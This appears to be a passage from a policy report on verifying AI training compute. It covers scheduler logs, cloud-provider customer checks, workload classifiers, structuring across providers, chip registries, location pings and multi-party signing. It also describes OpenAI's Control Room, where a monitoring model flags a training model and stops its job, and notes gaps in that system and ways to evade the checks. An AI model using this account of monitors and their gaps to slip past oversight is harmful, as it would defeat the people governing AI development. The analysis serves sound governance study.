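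The facility that analyses the evidence is probably the hardest part to agree on. It handles model weights, code and customers' conversations, and its verdict determines which chip-hours count as explained. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Alternatively, each side could run the same check on its own machines inside a sealed building, with the verdict released only if the results match. The fast chips that repeat the calculation need less trust if they don't receive the operator's claimed result, because they can then match it only by doing the work. A small, simple device can compare the results. If someone still corrupted the facility, it could approve work that never took place, and each false approval would free chip-hours for a hidden run.

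## Adding up compute across operators and countries

The account for one data centre can balance even if its chips did only part of a training run, because other operators' chips may have done the rest elsewhere. To find the run's total compute, somebody has to combine records from every operator that took part. Operators already record which chips are assigned to which jobs, because they need this information to run their clusters and bill their customers.

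### What a scheduler records

A scheduler is the program that assigns a cluster's servers to jobs. A user submits a job and states how many servers it needs. The scheduler gives the job an ID number, starts it when enough servers are free, and logs which servers it used and for how long. Other management software tracks each machine's temperature, power draw and network connection. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that cloud companies use such software to track which customers use which machines and to bill them.

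The log shows roughly which chips belonged to which training run, which chip counters don't record. For the ten thousand chips that trained either one model or ten, it would list either one job with ten thousand chips or ten jobs with a thousand chips each. A verifier could then add up the signed counter readings for the chips and hours in each job.

However, a job does not always match a training run. If the operator restarts a run after a fault, the scheduler may log the restart as a new job, so Meta's Llama 3 run, which had 466 interruptions, could have left hundreds of entries. One job can also train several models in turn. Someone has to work out which entries belong to the same run, and usually only the developer knows.

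The log is also an ordinary file on the operator's computers, so a developer that owns its cluster controls the evidence in its own inspection. Signed meters would establish the total compute used by all jobs, but an administrator could edit the log to change how much is attributed to each job without touching any chip.

### Control over a whole job

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses job records to stop work as well as to track it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out its safeguards from training to release. One of them can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system behind this safeguard, which tracks every research workload that runs a model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how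 it works:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identity number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks to run the model, the software that runs it checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions briefly instead of rechecking them each time. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to others.

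A 35-second delay hardly matters for a limit on total compute. In that time, ten thousand chips, each running at 10^15 operations a second, perform 3.5 × 10^20 operations, or 0.0035% of the European threshold. A single order can stop thousands of chips, even though none of them has information about the whole job.

But the check happens only when a job requests output from a model. Reinforcement learning does this constantly, but pre-training on stored text does not, so this check alone would presumably not stop a pre-training run. OpenAI also runs Control Room itself, so a regulator relying on it would need separate evidence that every job passes through the system and that the job numbers are accurate.

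### Cloud providers as intermediaries

A developer that rents chips does not control all the records of their use, because the cloud provider keeps its own and has a commercial reason to count every hour. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that providers act as intermediaries between developers and regulators, as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. Providers would keep records, check customers' claims and, where the law required it, refuse chips to developers without the necessary approval.

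| Provider's record | What it contains | Could the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Names, addresses, payment data | Yes, by giving false details |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Chip measurements | Use of processing units and memory | Yes, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
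| Code, data and settings | Details of the job itself | Providers do not normally collect these |

Billing records are the hardest for a customer to distort, but they contain the least information about the work. If a customer rents a thousand bare servers and runs its own scheduler on them, the provider knows how many servers the customer rented and for how long, but not how the customer divided them into jobs.

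The provider is also not independent when it is the developer, as when Google trains models in its own data centres. When Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon. Both sides of such a partnership gain from rapid progress, so they have an unusually strong incentive to agree on a false report. Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and possibly licences for providers.

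### Customer checks and chip-hours

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts banks' identity checks. A provider would verify a large customer's registration, directors and beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately control the company or own at least a quarter of it. The provider would also ask what the computing was for and whether the customer planned to sublet any.

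The checks would apply above a threshold of total operations, which the provider would estimate from chip-hours. At the rate used earlier for the H100, one chip-hour is 1.44 × 10^18 operations, so a customer would reach a threshold of 10^25 operations after about 6.9 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer with ten thousand chips would get these warnings after about 14 and 23 days and reach the threshold after 29. A customer with a hundred thousand chips would reach the threshold only 14 hours after the second warning.

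Such short notice may not matter much. Egan and Heim expect most customers to use either far less than the threshold or far more, and orders for thousands of chips usually involve negotiations with a sales team. The provider could therefore complete the checks before work starts. If the checks were unfinished when the customer reached the threshold, the provider would cut off access.

The chip-hour total is an upper limit on any one run at that provider, and it can be well above the compute used by the largest run. Egan and Heim note that experiments and repeated attempts can bring a project's total to two to four times the compute of the training itself. A customer that has used 10^25 operations may therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^24 of them.

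The United States began to set up such a system under Executive Order 14110, which called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The order has since been revoked, but Ansari considers it evidence that reporting by cloud providers is workable. Nobody found out how complete the reports would be if customers tried to avoid being reported.

### Classifying workloads

Providers could narrow these totals if they could tell training from other work. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads with ten different model designs. Ansari interprets the figure as accuracy in identifying AI training, which is a broader claim than the data support.

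Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe the labelled data in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. They ran 3,430 jobs on a university cluster with two GPUs per server and recorded measurements such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Every labelled job was training, so a score on these data measures how well a program distinguishes one kind of neural network from another, not whether it can tell training from answering users' questions. In their own tests, the best program was right 93% of the time using a minute from the middle of each job, but 83% using the first minute, perhaps because many jobs begin by loading data similarly.

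The jobs were also small and used standard software, and nobody was trying to disguise them. Ansari notes that no one has systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion, and that their accuracy falls when a run is spread over several providers. The high-speed current measurements described earlier did detect disguised training, but they required a probe on the chip's power supply, which cloud companies do not normally have.

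Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are frontier training runs, and the program classifies both kinds of job correctly 95% of the time. On average it flags 9.5 of the ten training runs and 49.5 of the other 990 jobs, so about five in six flagged jobs are harmless. Heim and colleagues would first select the few customers with enough chips to train a frontier model, then ask them to declare their work, and use the program only to decide which declarations need a closer look.

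### When no provider has the total

American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Some customers responded by dividing large sums among several banks or days so that no single transaction required a report. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime in itself. For years the authorities barely enforced the reporting rule and many banks ignored it. Egan and Heim recount that after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, banks reported much more and customers also tried harder to avoid the reports.

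Compute structuring creates the same ambiguity as chip counters, except that each record covers thousands of chips. Suppose four cloud providers each supply the same customer with 7.8 × 10^24 operations. Each provider's total is below the European threshold, but together they supply 3.1 × 10^25. The customer may have trained one model using about three times the threshold, or four models below it.

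A provider can compare its own data centres and look for one customer behind several accounts, but it has no access to a competitor's records. Kryś and colleagues think a provider might notice a divided training run from the volume of data leaving a cluster and the network addresses it goes to, but they expect this to be difficult unless providers share information. Low-communication training makes detection harder because it sends less data between clusters.

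Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that a well-chosen threshold would discourage structuring. A new generation of models typically needed about ten times as much compute as the last. If legislators set the threshold just above existing models, a developer would have to divide the training of its next model among more than ten providers, and few companies had enough chips to take part. Better algorithms, like those behind the Claude models of 2026, have weakened this argument. If a better model no longer requires ten times the compute, a developer might need only a few providers.

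### What providers would have to share

To add up a customer's use across companies, providers need to identify customers the same way and measure computing in the same unit over the same period. They also need legal permission, because American antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell one another. Egan and Heim point out that US authorities have accepted well-designed exchanges of information about cyberattacks, and they recommend similar guidance for computing.

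Providers would not have to reveal their full customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the entries that two lists have in common. In one version, a public function H turns each customer's registration number x into a number in a suitable mathematical group. The first provider raises H(x) to a secret power a, and the second raises the result to its own secret power b. They treat the second provider's list in the same way but in the opposite order. Since

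(H(x)^a)^b = (H(x)^b)^a,

a customer on both lists produces the same final number twice. The other entries look random to anyone without the secret powers.

The providers could then add up a shared customer's chip-hours without disclosing their individual figures. Each provider splits its figure into random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. Each provider then publishes the sum of the parts it holds, and those sums add up to the customer's total. This requires at least three providers, because with only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's.

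The calculation protects confidentiality but does not verify the inputs. A provider can lower the total by entering a low figure, and a customer can avoid being matched by using a different company at each provider. The identity checks therefore have to find the owners behind those companies. Even with a correct total, the providers would need evidence about traffic between the sites, or the developer's records, to determine how many models the customer had trained.

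### Knowing which chips exist

Reports from cloud providers do not cover chips that a developer owns or that nobody has declared. A chip registry would cover these chips by recording the identity number of every advanced chip when it leaves the factory, along with each later sale or transfer. Closed-set budgets and random inspections also require the resulting list of chips and owners.

A complete list would let an authority exclude many owners without examining their work. At the earlier rate, a run of 10^25 operations needs about 3,200 H100s for 90 days. Owners with fewer chips could not reach the threshold in that time unless they also used someone else's.

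Smuggling is the clearest evidence that such a list would have gaps. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each worked at the H100's rate, they could perform 1.4 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, 140 times the European threshold. The chips probably went to many buyers, so this total measures the missing capacity rather than the size of a likely training run.

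The estimate is very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, and statistical models use these cases to estimate how much smuggling remains undetected. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of CSET's report on tracking chips, told Tavenner that it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of the trade is hidden. The true total is twice the detected number if 50% is hidden and ten times that number if 90% is. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it.

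### Checking where a chip is

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at CSET compared several ways to check a chip's location, including inspections in person or by video, satellite positioning and timed signals. They asked whether the result was accurate, secure and verifiable by outsiders, and whether the check was repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria.

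The timed method, called ping-based location verification, measures how long a message takes to travel from a trusted server to the chip and back. If the round trip takes t seconds and no signal travels faster than v, the distance d between them satisfies

d ≤ v × t / 2.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 4 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away, or 600 if the signal could travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Either way, the chip cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply proves little, because congestion or an indirect route can also cause delay. The chip must sign its reply with a private key, or a different device near the server could reply in its place. The result depends on that key staying inside the chip and on the honesty of whoever runs the servers.

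CSET's researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of them. Feldgoise still sees serious limitations in timed signals and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location verification for AI chips. It was still a proposal when the CSET interview appeared on 30 October 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the bill will lapse unless it becomes law by then, either alone or as part of a larger package such as the annual defence bill.

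A location check can reveal that a registered chip has left its declared site, which helps keep the list of chips accurate. It does not show what the chip is doing or which other chips are running the same job. Chips in two countries could pass every check while training a single model.

### Privacy, sovereignty and control

Records of a company's chip-hours can reveal when it is training a large model and roughly how large the model is, information that competitors would want. Heim and colleagues would limit reports to customers above a high threshold, and would let providers keep detailed measurements private unless they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects most customers, but it lets providers decide what looks suspicious, even when a provider also develops AI and the customer is its competitor.

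Reporting across borders is more contentious. Heim and colleagues note that European courts have twice overturned arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and in 2022 the American government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts. A foreign customer therefore has reason to fear that information collected for AI safety will be used for other purposes. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the government of the customer's own country, which would pass on only what an agreement required. Someone would still have to add up the national figures, and any state could understate its own.

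Countries could also stay out of the system and attract developers with looser rules. Heim and colleagues consider making access to advanced chips conditional on joining. This might work as long as the United States and its allies control the supply, but it would give other countries another reason to build their own chips.

A system that can stop jobs or withhold licences gives its owner power over everyone who depends on the chips it controls. One safeguard is for the hardware or software to accept an order only if at least k of n parties have signed it, so that no government or company can issue one alone. Petrie's proposal for chip licences is the strictest case, requiring all n parties to sign.

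If each party has a probability q of being corrupt or under somebody else's control, independently of the others, the chance that enough of them could issue an improper order is

P = Σ_{j=k}^{n} (n choose j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n−j).

The table uses q = 10%, and also assumes a 10% chance that each party is absent or refuses a justified request.

| Approvals needed | Chance of an improper order | Chance that a justified order fails |
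|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five signatures reduces both the risk of an improper order and the risk that a justified one is blocked. Requiring all five almost eliminates improper orders but lets any party block a justified one. If chips run until they receive an order to stop, a veto keeps them running, but if they need regular licences to continue, any party can shut down all the others' chips by refusing to sign. The figures also assume that the parties act independently, but five agencies of one government, or five states in a close alliance, may all yield to the same pressure.
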